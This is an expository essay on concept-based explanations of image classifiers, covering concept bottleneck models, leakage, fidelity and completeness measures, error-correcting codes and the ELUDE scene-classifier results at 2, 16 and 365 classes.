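# Why concept-based explanations weaken as the number of classes grows

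## What a concept-based explanation is and how it is scored

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's output using concepts, which are features with human-readable names, such as "striped" or "has a sink", that an image either has or lacks. An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as types of room or species of bird. An ordinary classifier is a black-box model because its internal features have no assigned meaning. A concept-based explanation lists named features that a person can check against the image.

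How well such a list separates classes depends on the classes. The concepts "sky" and "floor" are nearly enough to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. But two species of sparrow can both be small, brown and streaked, with short conical beaks. A list of those concepts is identical for both species, so no formula can use it to tell them apart. If the species are equally common, anyone who relies on the list will be right half the time. Separating them requires a finer-grained concept, meaning one that holds for only one of the species, such as a dark spot on the breast.

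Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) generalised this intuition in *ELUDE*. They claimed that as a classifier grows more complex, for instance by gaining classes, labelled concepts account for a smaller share of its predictions. This combines two claims, one about the number of classes and one about their similarity. With more classes, the concepts have to rule out more alternatives, even if no two classes look alike. With more similar classes, the concepts have to distinguish classes that look alike and share most of their concepts, which is difficult even for a single pair. The two usually occur together because people tend to get from a few classes to hundreds by splitting broad categories into narrow ones. But a classifier can also have many classes with little similarity, such as 200 very different objects, or only a few classes that are hard to tell apart, such as two similar sparrows.

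### Building the concepts in, or fitting them afterwards

One way to get an explanation in terms of concepts is to build the classifier around them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this design its current name and form. The idea itself was older: researchers had used it around 2009 to recognise faces and identify animals, before neural networks trained directly from pixels to labels overtook it in accuracy. The 2020 recipe takes such a network, resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the label of its concept. The resulting concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes

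x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ), or in one line ŷ = f(g(x)).

Here x is the image, g(x) is a list of k concept scores, and f predicts the class from those scores alone, often with a single linear layer. A user can therefore overwrite a score and recompute the prediction. For example, a radiologist who realises that a supposed bone spur on a knee x-ray is an artefact can correct the bone spur score and see whether the predicted severity of arthritis changes.

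Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. Independent training fits g on the images and f on the true concept labels, separately. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f on the scores g produces. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error, so reducing the class error can also change the concept scores.

A post-hoc explanation leaves the classifier alone and fits a separate formula to its outputs. This takes a probe dataset, which Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, describe as a set of images with concept labels, typically different from the images that trained the classifier. For each probe image, ELUDE's formula computes

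predicted class ≈ the class with the highest value of W·A(x) + b,

where A(x) is a list of zeros and ones marking which concepts annotators found in the image, W holds one weight per concept and class, and b is a constant for each class. The fitting procedure picks the weights that best reproduce the classifier's own predictions, mistakes included. It also charges a price for the total size of the weights (an L1 penalty), which drives most of them to exactly zero and keeps the list short.

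For a network that sorts scenes into indoor and outdoor, the procedure started with 112 concepts and kept six:

outdoor score = b + 2.14·sky − 1.59·floor + 1.44·tree − 1.32·wall + 0.87·building − 0.61·ceiling.

The formula starts with the constant b. It adds 2.14 if the picture contains sky, 1.44 for a tree and 0.87 for a building. It subtracts 1.59 for a floor, 1.32 for a wall and 0.61 for a ceiling. If the total is above zero, the prediction is "outdoor". Because the formula is a logistic regression, each weight also corresponds to a change in the odds. Sky multiplies the odds of "outdoor" by about 8.5, and a ceiling divides them by about 1.8.

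A street with sky, a tree and a building scores +4.45 before the constant b is added, and a kitchen with a floor, a wall and a ceiling scores −3.52. A walled courtyard with sky, a building, a floor and a wall scores only +0.10, so b largely determines the decision.

(One caution about such weights: they record which concepts went along with which outputs on the probe images. The fitting never opens the network, so two networks with the same outputs would receive the same six terms whatever went on inside them.)

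An explanation can have many more than six terms. In an example from Ramaswamy and colleagues, the explanation for the single class "bedroom", in a classifier with 365 types of scene, uses 37 concepts. It begins with bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5), sky (+1.3) and sofa (−1.3) and ends with flower (−0.1). More than half of the weights are negative, and several of the larger negative weights are for living-room furniture. The negative weights presumably help rule out similar classes, since a bed alone does little to distinguish a bedroom from a hotel room.

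### What a concept score can carry

The zeros and ones in A(x) are binary scores. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) compare them with probabilities (a bed is present with probability 0.74) and unrestricted real numbers, and rank binary scores as the easiest for people to reason with. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found that most CBMs nevertheless use continuous scores. For example, the sequential and joint models of Koh and colleagues pass f the raw real-valued scores from which the concept probabilities are computed.

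A continuous concept score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose the score for "bed" tends to be 0.95 in bedrooms and 0.85 in hotel rooms. Both scores round to yes, which is correct because both rooms have a bed. But the classifier f receives the unrounded scores, so it can use a threshold of 0.9 to tell the rooms apart by a difference that the label "bed" doesn't describe.

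*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces this to the training objective, which requires each score to predict its concept but allows it to contain other information. In the worst case, a component could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

The name for this is leakage: class information that concept scores carry, or that travels around them, and that the named concepts do not express. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the class. Task leakage occurs when

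I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

that is, when the model's version of "bed" is more informative about the class than the actual presence of a bed. Leakage between concepts has the same form, with another concept Cⱼ in place of Y. Some models also have an open bypass, an extra channel from the image to f that skips the concepts altogether, and Espinosa Zarlenga counts what flows through it as leakage too.

Hard CBMs round every predicted score to yes or no before passing it on. This removes the decimals, but the network's mistakes about a concept can still correlate with the class. Ramaswamy and colleagues give some idea of how much the encoding matters. They fitted explanations to the full outputs of an indoor/outdoor network. The average distance between the explanations' outputs and the network's was 4.20 with annotators' yes-or-no labels and 0.93 with real-valued scores. But the real-valued scores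 come from the network's own features and the labels come from people, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decimals.

Researchers disagree about whether leakage is a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists nearly always lack something the task needs, so a strictly leak-free model must either lose accuracy or not attempt the task. He therefore considers some leakage benign, provided that accuracy still improves when a user corrects the concepts. He also points out that with an incomplete list, even a leak-free CBM cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems right, and it is a good defence of leaky CBMs as tools for prediction and correction. But it does not show that the concept names explain any more of a prediction, so leaked information should still count as unexplained.

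### Accuracy, fidelity and completeness

Accuracy is the share of images for which a prediction matches the true label. Fidelity is the share of a model's predictions that the explanation reproduces. If a network wrongly labels a greenhouse "outdoor" and the six-term formula does the same, the shared error raises the formula's fidelity but lowers its accuracy. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Espinosa Zarlenga uses "task fidelity" to mean accuracy, and Ramaswamy and colleagues also consider a stricter fidelity that requires the explanation to match the model's scores for every class, not just the top-scoring one.

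Fidelity is the natural measure for a post-hoc explanation. It is nearly uninformative for a CBM, because the model by design computes its prediction from its own concept scores. It is more useful to ask how accurate the CBM is and whether its scores measure the concepts named in their labels.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure of whether a set of concepts is sufficient. Their completeness score is

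η = (best accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance).

Computing the numerator requires training a small network to map the concept scores back into the classifier's internal activations. The classifier's remaining layers then use those activations to make predictions. A score of 1 means the concepts suffice for the model's full accuracy, and 0 means they do no better than random guessing. Both terms measure accuracy against the true labels, so a set of concepts could score 1 while leading to different mistakes from the model's. Fidelity would reveal that difference.

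Completeness is a property of a whole set of concepts, not of each concept in it. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs whether an odd number of m independent yes-or-no features are present. Someone who knows all but one of the features can still only guess at chance level, so η is 0, and adding the last feature raises it to 1. The missing breast spot has the same effect on a smaller scale, for one pair of sparrows.

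Subtracting chance accuracy matters when comparing models with different numbers of classes. Suppose a model is 80% accurate and its concepts alone reach 60%. With two equally common classes, chance is 50% and completeness is (60 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 0.33. With 200 equally common classes, chance is 0.5% and completeness is 0.75. Measures without this correction overrate explanations of two-class models, where a constant answer already gets half the cases right. They can therefore make explanations seem to weaken more steeply than they do as the number of classes grows.

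### Why a fall in accuracy proves little

Black-box models also lose accuracy as the number of classes grows. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, derive how fast this happens when classes are drawn at random from a larger population, and their calculation doesn't involve concepts. For a given test image, let u be the probability that its true class outscores one randomly drawn rival. The true class outscores k − 1 independent rivals with probability u^(k−1), so the expected accuracy with k classes is the average of u^(k−1) over test images. If u is 0.99 for every image, accuracy is 99% with two classes, 91% with ten and under 14% with 200.

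The derivation assumes that each class gets its scoring function independently of the others, which multilayer neural networks violate. For those there is direct evidence. Cao, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Class Arena*, trained ResNets, a standard family of image networks, on random subsets of between 2 and 1,000 classes from the photo collection ImageNet, and tested each network on the classes it had trained on. Accuracy rose as the number of classes fell. (The retraining was essential: networks trained on all 1,000 classes and merely tested on a few did not improve.)

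Even for black-box models, accuracy depends on much more than the number of classes. In the same work, the best of ten architectures reached 99.87% accuracy on a dataset with 43 classes of traffic signs and 43.83% on one with 47 classes of textures. Those datasets differ in many ways besides how similar their classes are, but a score based on image similarity also had correlations of at least 0.88 with ResNet accuracy on small subsets.

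A drop in an explanation's raw score could reflect weak concepts or just a harder task. Telling these apart requires a ceiling, which is the best fidelity or accuracy reachable on the same images without restriction to the concepts. For a post-hoc explanation, Ramaswamy and colleagues find the ceiling by training a linear layer on the network's own internal features to reproduce its predictions on the probe images. In the indoor/outdoor case the ceiling was 97.7%, and the six concepts reached 95.7%. The ceiling is below 100% partly because the probe images come from a different dataset than the network's training images. With the scenes in 16 classes the ceiling was only 78.0%, so a drop of nearly twenty points in raw fidelity between the two cases would not be evidence of weaker concepts.

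*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compares a CBM's accuracy with that of a linear classifier trained directly on the same image encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. A better encoder raises the accuracy a CBM can reach, and that gain should not be credited to the CBM.

The relevant measures are therefore the gap to the ceiling and the share of the ceiling that the concepts recover. Both are useful because one can improve while the other gets worse. Concepts that reach 78% under a ceiling of 90% leave a gap of 12 points and recover 87% of the ceiling. Concepts that reach 30% under a ceiling of 40% leave a smaller gap of 10 points but recover only 75% of the ceiling.

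Leakage complicates both measures for CBMs. On bird photographs, Koh and colleagues' jointly trained model closed most of the accuracy gap to a standard network, but it was also the model whose concept scores could adapt to the class. Tapli and colleagues warn that a CBM can be highly accurate even when its concepts are unrelated to the images. A wide gap is fair evidence that the concepts are incomplete or that the model doesn't detect them well enough, but a narrow gap supports the concept names only if the scores are yes-or-no labels from annotators, or if someone has checked what other information the scores contain.

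## Ten yes-or-no concepts and a growing number of classes

A made-up case with ten yes-or-no concepts lets us check the argument that a fixed list of concepts works less well as the number of classes grows. Each class has a concept signature, the list of concepts typically present and absent in its images, and the classifier picks the class whose signature best fits the image. Ten concepts allow only 1,024 signatures, so as we add classes, their signatures must become more similar. The classifier sometimes misreads a concept, and a misreading is more likely to lead to the wrong class when another class has a nearly identical signature, so accuracy falls. We assume that the image always contains enough information to determine the class, so the highest possible accuracy is 100% and any shortfall comes from the concepts.

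### Counting signatures

K yes-or-no concepts allow at most 2^K signatures, so ten allow 1,024. Distinguishing 200 classes takes at least 8 concepts (2⁷ is 128), and 1,000 classes take at least 10. Classes that share a signature, like the two sparrows, cannot be told apart. If m equally common classes share one signature, no formula can get more than 1/m of their images right.

Concept lists in use are far longer than this minimum. Three of the datasets in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) have 143 concepts for 10 classes, 892 for 100 classes and 112 for 200 species of bird. The minimums for those numbers of classes are 4, 7 and 8 concepts.

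The minimum goes up if each class may use only a few concepts, which matters because people can only take in a short list. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove a bound of this kind for features inside neural networks, and the same count applies to signatures. With d concepts, of which at least one and at most k are present in each class, the number of signatures is at most

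C(d,1) + C(d,2) + … + C(d,k),

where C(d,j) is the number of ways to choose j concepts out of d. For ten concepts and at most three present, that is 10 + 45 + 120 = 175, which is too few for 200 classes.

Having enough signatures would be little use if it took a complicated formula to read them. But a linear formula is enough. Let xⱼ be 1 if the image has concept j and 0 if it doesn't, and let sⱼ be the same for the signature of a class. Score each class by

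Σ(2sⱼ − 1)xⱼ − Σsⱼ.

A concept in the signature has weight +1 and adds −1 to the constant, so it contributes xⱼ − 1, which is 0 if the image has the concept and −1 if it doesn't. A concept outside the signature contributes −xⱼ, which is −1 if the image has the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The score is therefore minus the number of concepts on which the image and the signature disagree. For example, if the signature for a bedroom is "bed, no sink, window", the score is bed − sink + window − 2. An image with a bed and a window but no sink scores 0. An image with a sink and a window but no bed scores −2, because it differs from the signature on both bed and sink.

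This linear formula has the same form as the one in *ELUDE*. If every image matches its class's signature and the classifier identifies every concept correctly, ten concepts are enough for the formula to sort images into 1,024 classes without error. So the number of possible signatures doesn't by itself explain why explanations weaken as classes are added.

### Adding mistakes

Suppose the classifier reads each concept correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. This figure is plausible, at least for human labels. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) had people label photographs of everyday objects with 64 attributes (the older word for concepts), and paid annotators agreed with each other 84.1% of the time. If two annotators are equally reliable and err independently, this means each is right about 91% of the time.

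Consider two equally common classes. Concepts on which they agree are no help in choosing between them, so the choice comes down to a majority vote among the concepts on which they differ. If they differ on one concept, the error is 10%. If they differ on three, at least two readings must be wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time. For five it is 0.9%, and for all ten, counting ties as half an error, it is 0.09%. (A second differing concept on top of one gains nothing in this setup. The two readings can now disagree with each other, and the resulting ties cancel the benefit.)

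The Hamming distance between two signatures is the number of concepts on which they differ, and the minimum distance, d, is the smallest Hamming distance between any two classes. The nearest signature is still the right one after up to (d − 1)/2 mistakes, rounded down. To correct any single mistake, each class needs its own signature and the ten variants with one wrong reading to itself. That takes up 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns, so at most 93 classes fit. With 200 classes, some pair must therefore differ on only one or two concepts.

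The table gives the accuracy for equally common classes with well-spaced signatures.

| Number of classes | Minimum distance | Accuracy with ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 8 | 5 | at least 93% |
| 64 | 3 | at least 74% |
| 512 | 2 | 39% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 35% |

In the last row, every pattern belongs to some class, so any single mistake produces a wrong answer and accuracy is 0.9¹⁰. The decline in this example therefore requires both crowding and mistakes.

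Adding surprisingly few concepts to the list relieves the crowding. With readings that are 90% reliable, two classes at distance d get confused with probability at most 0.6^d. Summing over all rivals gives an error of at most (M − 1) × 0.6^d for M classes, where d is the minimum distance. A minimum distance of 20 is therefore enough to guarantee an error below 1% for 200 classes, and 23 is enough for 1,000.

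Accuracy also depends on how the formula combines the concepts. A rule that requires an exact match on all ten concepts fails after one misreading, and a misreading becomes more likely as concepts are added. In a linear formula, the correct readings can outweigh a wrong one. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports an experiment on bird photographs and on ten classes of small images, with models retrained for each random subset of the concepts. As the number of concepts grew, models that used Boolean formulas (combinations of "and", "or" and "not") lost accuracy, while linear and other flexible models gained.

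### Designed codes and named concepts

Engineers use the same idea to send messages over noisy lines, adding redundant digits so that the receiver can correct a few mistakes. Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, applied it to classification. They gave each class a string of zeros and ones, trained one yes-or-no classifier for each position, and chose the class whose string was nearest to the outputs. For the ten handwritten digits, they show a 15-position code in which any two strings differ in at least seven positions, so it can correct any three mistakes.

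They contrast it with a code built from six named features: vertical line, horizontal line, diagonal line, closed curve, curve open to the left and curve open to the right. The digits 4 and 5 differ only in the curve open to the left. In the table as printed, 0 and 8 have the same code because each has only a closed curve.

Dietterich and Bakiri attribute the small distances to the way people choose features. People often add a feature just to separate two particular classes, so those two differ on that feature alone. Adding the dark breast spot to the list makes it possible to tell the sparrows apart, but it raises the distance between them only from zero to one. If the spot is read correctly 90% of the time, one sparrow in ten still gets the wrong name.

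Suppose instead that ten similar species each have one mark of their own. Any two species then differ on two concepts, and accuracy is only 59%, because the classifier may mistakenly detect any of the nine other marks. Ten concepts arranged as a code would distinguish eight classes with at least 93% accuracy.

Dietterich and Bakiri compared the two kinds of code on a real task, pronouncing English text letter by letter. Decision trees got 66.7% of letters right with named features and 74.3% with the error-correcting code. For neural networks, the figures were 71.5% and 74.9%. The longest error-correcting code in these experiments had 159 positions, so part of the gain may come from using more yes-or-no questions.

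A much more recent paper, *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers* (Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026), compared the shortest possible code with a well-separated one on subsets of ImageNet. For 256 classes, the shortest code has eight questions, and some pairs of classes differ on only one of them. The well-separated code has one question for every pair of classes ("is the image from one of these two?"). That makes 32,640 questions, and any two classes differ on 508 of them.

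| Classes | Error, shortest code | Error, well-separated code | Error, ordinary linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 128 | 68.2% | 10.2% | 12.1% |
| 256 | 87.1% | 12.8% | 15.6% |

So forcing a decision through yes-or-no questions doesn't in itself reduce accuracy, even with 256 classes. But distance doesn't fully explain why the shortest code's error rose. If its questions err independently, an error of 12.6% on four questions means each is about 97% reliable, and an error of 87.1% on eight questions means each is about 77% reliable. The questions had become harder, presumably because each now divided 256 classes into two arbitrary halves. The made-up example doesn't account for this, since it keeps reliability at a constant 90%.

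However, the questions in designed codes usually have no names. In the 15-position digit code, the answer to the second question is yes for 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9, which share no obvious visual feature. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2013), in *Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition*, looked for a compromise with an algorithm that picks attributes which separate the classes well and which a classifier can learn. Some of the results had natural names, such as small land animals against ocean animals. Another explains very little, since the best available description was "like rodent vs. tiger and cloven hoof animals".

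Named concepts follow the way people describe things, so similar classes share most of them. If 112 concepts each split 200 bird species randomly in half, two species would differ on 56 concepts on average, and even the closest pair would typically differ on about 35. If each concept were identified with 90% reliability, mistakes in naming the species would be negligible. But real field marks aren't random, and a longer list of them mainly adds differences between birds that were already easy to tell apart.

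Concepts also overlap. In the photographs of Farhadi and colleagues, "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71. If two of the ten concepts always occur together, the second adds no new signatures, so the ten can distinguish no more classes than nine could.

Early work on attributes ran into these problems. *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) described 50 kinds of animals by 85 attributes so that a classifier could recognise an animal from its description without any training pictures of it. This requires animals to share attributes, since a system can only recognise an unfamiliar striped animal if it has learned "striped" from other animals. But a shared attribute doesn't help distinguish the animals that share it. Farhadi and colleagues found that cats and dogs could have identical values on all 64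 of their attributes, although five yes-or-no attributes are enough in principle to tell 20 classes apart. Even with the annotators' own labels instead of image recognition, a simple probabilistic classifier reached only 74%, though it treats attributes as independent within a class and another formula might do somewhat better. Farhadi and colleagues responded by adding 1,000 attributes that came from random comparisons, such as cats against dogs, and didn't need names.

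### How much the concepts reveal about the class

The calculations so far depend on particular signatures. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, gives a limit that holds for every choice of signatures and every formula. For M equally common classes, in the form used in *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026),

error ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

Here I is the mutual information between the class and the concept readings, in bits. A perfectly reliable yes-or-no concept supplies at most one bit. One that is 90% reliable supplies at most 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty that the mistakes introduce. Ten such concepts supply at most 5.3 bits. Picking out one class in 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the error is at least 1 − (5.3 + 1)/10, or 37%. For 200 classes it is at least 17%. Below 80 classes, the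 inequality gives no lower bound above zero.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a slightly stronger version,

I ≥ log₂ M − h(error) − error × log₂(M − 1),

which can also tell us how many concepts are necessary. For 99% accuracy on 200 classes, I must be at least 7.5 bits, which takes at least 15 concepts with 90% reliability instead of the 8 that counting requires. For 1,000 classes the minimum is 19 instead of 10. These are still small numbers next to the 112 or 892 concepts on real lists.

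Both versions can badly underestimate the error that neighbouring classes cause because, as the same work shows, the inequality is exact only when mistakes spread evenly over all the wrong classes. Suppose 200 classes form 100 pairs, the two classes in each pair share a signature that no other pair has, and the classifier reads every concept perfectly. The concepts then provide log₂ 100 = 6.6 of the 7.6 bits needed. The simple inequality allows an error of zero and the stronger one an error of 8%, but the actual error is 50% because the missing bit is the one that separates the two members of each pair. An explanation can thus contain most of the information about the class without showing why the classifier chose one class over its neighbour.

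### Relaxing the assumptions

The counting bound no longer applies if concept scores can take any value. Two real numbers are then enough to separate 200 classes. Each class is assigned a direction, equally spaced around a circle, and is scored by how closely the image's direction agrees with its own. This formula is also linear. Large networks do something similar in more dimensions. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks with far more classes than internal features and found that training spreads the classes out so that the smallest margin between a class and its rivals is as large as possible. But the margins still shrink as classes are added, and with 200 classes on the circle, neighbouring classes are only 1.8 degrees apart.

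*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how many graded concepts are needed to separate classes. It assumes that an encoder turns each image into a list of d numbers, and that a linear formula can separate the classes using those numbers. If the concepts are scores along randomly chosen directions, they preserve that separation with high probability once there are on the order of d of them. So the requirement depends on the size of the encoder's output, and the "concepts" needn't mean anything, which is the leakage problem again.

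Some of the benefit of graded scores is legitimate, since a score of 0.55 for "striped" rightly keeps the formula from relying on it much. It is hard to tell from accuracy alone how much of the benefit is of this kind. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) rounded the scores of an ordinary concept bottleneck model to yes or no, and accuracy on bird photographs fell substantially. That drop would be expected whether or not the benefit was legitimate.

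Greater distance between signatures also helps when scores are graded. In *Additional Remarks on Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition* (2013), Yu and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2ε/ρ, where ε is the average distance between an image's scores and the signature of its class, and ρ is the smallest distance between two signatures. A misclassified image must lie more than ρ/2 from its own signature, and if the average distance is ε, at most a fraction 2ε/ρ of the images can lie that far away. The number of classes doesn't appear in the bound, though it can affect both ε and ρ.

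**Unequal reliability.** Concepts that are 90% reliable on average can still separate some classes poorly. If nine concepts are 93% reliable and the tenth is 63% reliable, two classes that differ only on the tenth have an error of 37%, and the other nine concepts can't reduce it. The best formula weights each concept by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its reliability, so one concept at 99% counts for about as much as eleven at 60%. Even classes that differ on several concepts may therefore be poorly separated if all of those concepts are hard to see.

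If a branch covers a sparrow's breast, the classifier may misread the spot, the streaks and the colour of the breast together. Three concepts that always fail together are no more reliable than one, so the error stays at 10% instead of falling to 2.8%, as it would if their errors were independent.

Not all correlation is harmful. Kumoi and colleagues show that a disturbance common to all readings cancels out when the classifier compares two classes whose signatures contain the same number of yeses. A disturbance tied to particular classes doesn't cancel, and in their model it limits the useful distance, so that beyond some point further questions stop helping. On small subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a code with 2.5 to 4.5 times the distance of another had an error 0.2 percentage points higher. Most of the correlation they measured between the classifiers' errors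 fitted the class-level pattern, although their model didn't correctly predict the size of the difference.

### Many classes or similar classes

The two sparrows that differ on one concept are classified with 90% accuracy. Suppose we extend the list of concepts and add eight classes, such as vehicles and furniture, that differ from the sparrows and from each other on at least 20 concepts. Each new class adds at most 0.004 percentage points to the error on any other class. Accuracy on the sparrows stays at about 90%, the new classes are almost always classified correctly, and average accuracy rises to about 98%. If the eight new classes are instead four more pairs of lookalikes, and each pair differs from the others on many concepts, average accuracy stays at about 90%, even though the number of classes is still ten.

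An experiment on brain scans shows that a model's accuracy depends on which classes it must choose between, as well as how many. *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) used scans of nine people thinking about 60 nouns. From each scan, a model predicted the answers to 218 questions, such as "can you hold it?", and then picked the noun whose known answers were nearest. The correct noun was always one the model had not trained on. When choosing between two such nouns, the model was right 80.9% of the time. Among 941 nouns, it was right in 26 of 540 attempts, which is far above chance but under 5%. It did even worse among only 60 nouns, with 12 of 540 correct, because the other 59 were the nouns it had trained on and its predictions tended to be closer to them.

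The near misses among the 941 nouns were also mostly similar things. For one participant's "celery" scan, for example, the model ranked beet, artichoke, grape and cabbage above celery. More generally, in Palatucci and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the number of mistakes a class can tolerate depends on how close its signature is to those of other classes.

Among studies of image classifiers with named concepts, *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) comes closest to separating the effect of the number of classes from the effect of their similarity. It starts with a dataset of ten classes and 18 concepts, then adds five or ten classes that are either similar or dissimilar to the original ones. Predictions were generally more stable under small changes to the image when the added classes were dissimilar. This result concerns stability, not accuracy or fidelity, so it supports the argument only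 indirectly. But the comparison is the right one, because it changes the similarity of the classes while keeping the concepts and the number of classes fixed.

Adding classes does no harm if the new signatures stay far enough from the old ones. In the analysis of Kumoi and colleagues, the minimum distance between signatures, multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise, must grow faster than ln(M − 1), the logarithm of the number of rival classes. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, a long list of concepts can accommodate a great many distinct classes. But if the two most likely classes for an image differ on only a few concepts, the error stays above some fixed positive value, however many concepts separate the other classes.

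## One scene classifier explained at 2, 16 and 365 classes

The claim that concepts explain less as a classifier gains classes comes from an experiment on one scene classifier, which is still the closest thing to a direct test. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how many of the classifier's predictions a formula made of named concepts could reproduce at each of three levels of detail (2, 16 and 365 classes).

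The classifier is a ResNet18, a small ResNet model, trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Places365 also comes with two coarser groupings of these scenes, one into 16 groups, such as home/hotel, workplace and forest/field/jungle, and one into indoor and outdoor. The levels are nested, so a bedroom is also a home/hotel scene and an indoor scene.

The probe images come from ADE20k, a separate set of scene photographs in which annotators marked objects and parts of objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted their formulas on 11,839 of these images, used 3,947 to choose settings such as the strength of the L1 penalty, and tested the result on another 3,947. For 2 and 16 classes, they used as concepts the 112 objects and parts that occur in at least 150 of the fitting images.

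### Splitting a prediction into concepts and a remainder

ELUDE fits the concept formula first and then adds a remainder made of unnamed features, to capture what the concepts miss. The concept weights W minimise

Σᵢ CE(ŷᵢ, W·A(xᵢ)) + λ‖W‖₁,

where ŷᵢ is the class the network predicts for probe image i, A(xᵢ) is the image's list of yes-or-no concepts, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the formula gives ŷᵢ a high probability. The last term is the L1 penalty. With W held fixed, the method then chooses two more matrices, U and V, to minimise

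Σᵢ CE(ŷᵢ, W·A(xᵢ) + V·U·f(xᵢ)).

Here f(xᵢ) is the list of 512 numbers the network computes just before its last layer. U condenses them into r numbers, and V turns those into one score per class. r is the rank of the remainder, so a small r leaves only a few unnamed features to interpret.

The order matters because the network's last layer already turns f(x) into predictions. If the method fitted everything at once, it could copy that layer without using the concepts.

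But the remainder from the second step can also reuse information about the named concepts, since the 512 features contain information about beds and sky too. It can also make up for the L1 penalty, which shrinks the weights of the concepts it keeps. The rank is therefore a rough guide to how much the concept formula left out, not a count of missing concepts.

### The results

| | 2 classes | 16 classes | 365 classes |
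|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts available | 112 | 112 | 660 |
| Concepts used | 6 | 29 | not stated |
| Fidelity of the concepts alone | 95.7% | 46.2% | shown only in a plot |
| Ceiling | 97.7% | 78.0% | not stated |
| Fidelity with the remainder | not needed | over 75% at rank 8 | over 70% at rank 64 |

With two classes, the concepts recover 98% of the ceiling. With 16, they recover 59%. Correcting for chance, as Yeh and colleagues' completeness score does, lowers both shares. They would fall only slightly, to 96% and 56%, if the classes were equally common, but they aren't. If 30% of the network's predictions were home/hotel, for example, a formula that always predicted home/hotel would have a fidelity of 30%, and the corrected share for 16 classes would be only 34%.

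Four yes-or-no concepts can in principle distinguish 16 classes, and the formula used 29, so the fall can't be due to a shortage of concept combinations.

The 46.2% is an average over groups with very different results. The formula reproduced 99.0% of the network's home/hotel predictions and 93.5% of those for commercial buildings and towns. The figure was 60.6% for water, ice and snow, 40.2% for forests and fields, 14.2% for workplaces and 12.4% for shops and restaurants. Three more groups were between 3% and 7%, and the remaining seven were at zero. If each group counted equally, the average would be 21%.

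The formula scored 99.0% on home/hotel but below 15% on every other indoor group, so it was probably labelling most indoor pictures "home/hotel". That would produce a high score on home/hotel even if the formula couldn't recognise homes. It may have overused the labels for commercial buildings and towns in the same way outdoors.

Some of the zeros have a mechanical explanation. For three outdoor groups (man-made structures, fields and parks, and industrial sites), the penalty left only two concepts, floor and wall. Both weights are presumably negative, as they were for "outdoor" in the two-class formula. If a picture has neither a floor nor a wall, each group's score is just its constant, so the group with the largest constant always beats the other two, whatever else is in the picture.

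For the 365-class classifier, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the 121 scenes that the network predicted more than 25 times on ADE20k. The concept formula never predicted 46 of them, including the outside of a hotel, a berth and an arcade. It matched more than 80% of the network's predictions for only eight scenes: home office, bedroom, kitchen, dining room, bathroom, highway, street and skyscraper.

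Bedrooms are explained surprisingly well, given that Places365 also contains hotel rooms, youth hostels and a separate "bedchamber" class. Similarity to these classes alone would make bedrooms among the hardest scenes to explain. But bedrooms are also one of the most common scenes in ADE20k, so the fitting procedure had many examples of them, and explaining them correctly would improve the overall fit a lot.

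The same general concepts, such as sky, wall and ceiling, were important at all three levels. The concept list may have too few fine distinctions. Sky, for example, separates a street from a kitchen but not from a highway. An L1 penalty could also produce this result, because it favours concepts that are useful for many images. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the remainder contains

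For 16 classes, a rank-4 remainder raised fidelity from 46.2% to over 70%, and a rank-8 remainder raised it to over 75%, close to the ceiling. For 365 classes, fidelity passed 65% at rank 32 and 70% at rank 64.

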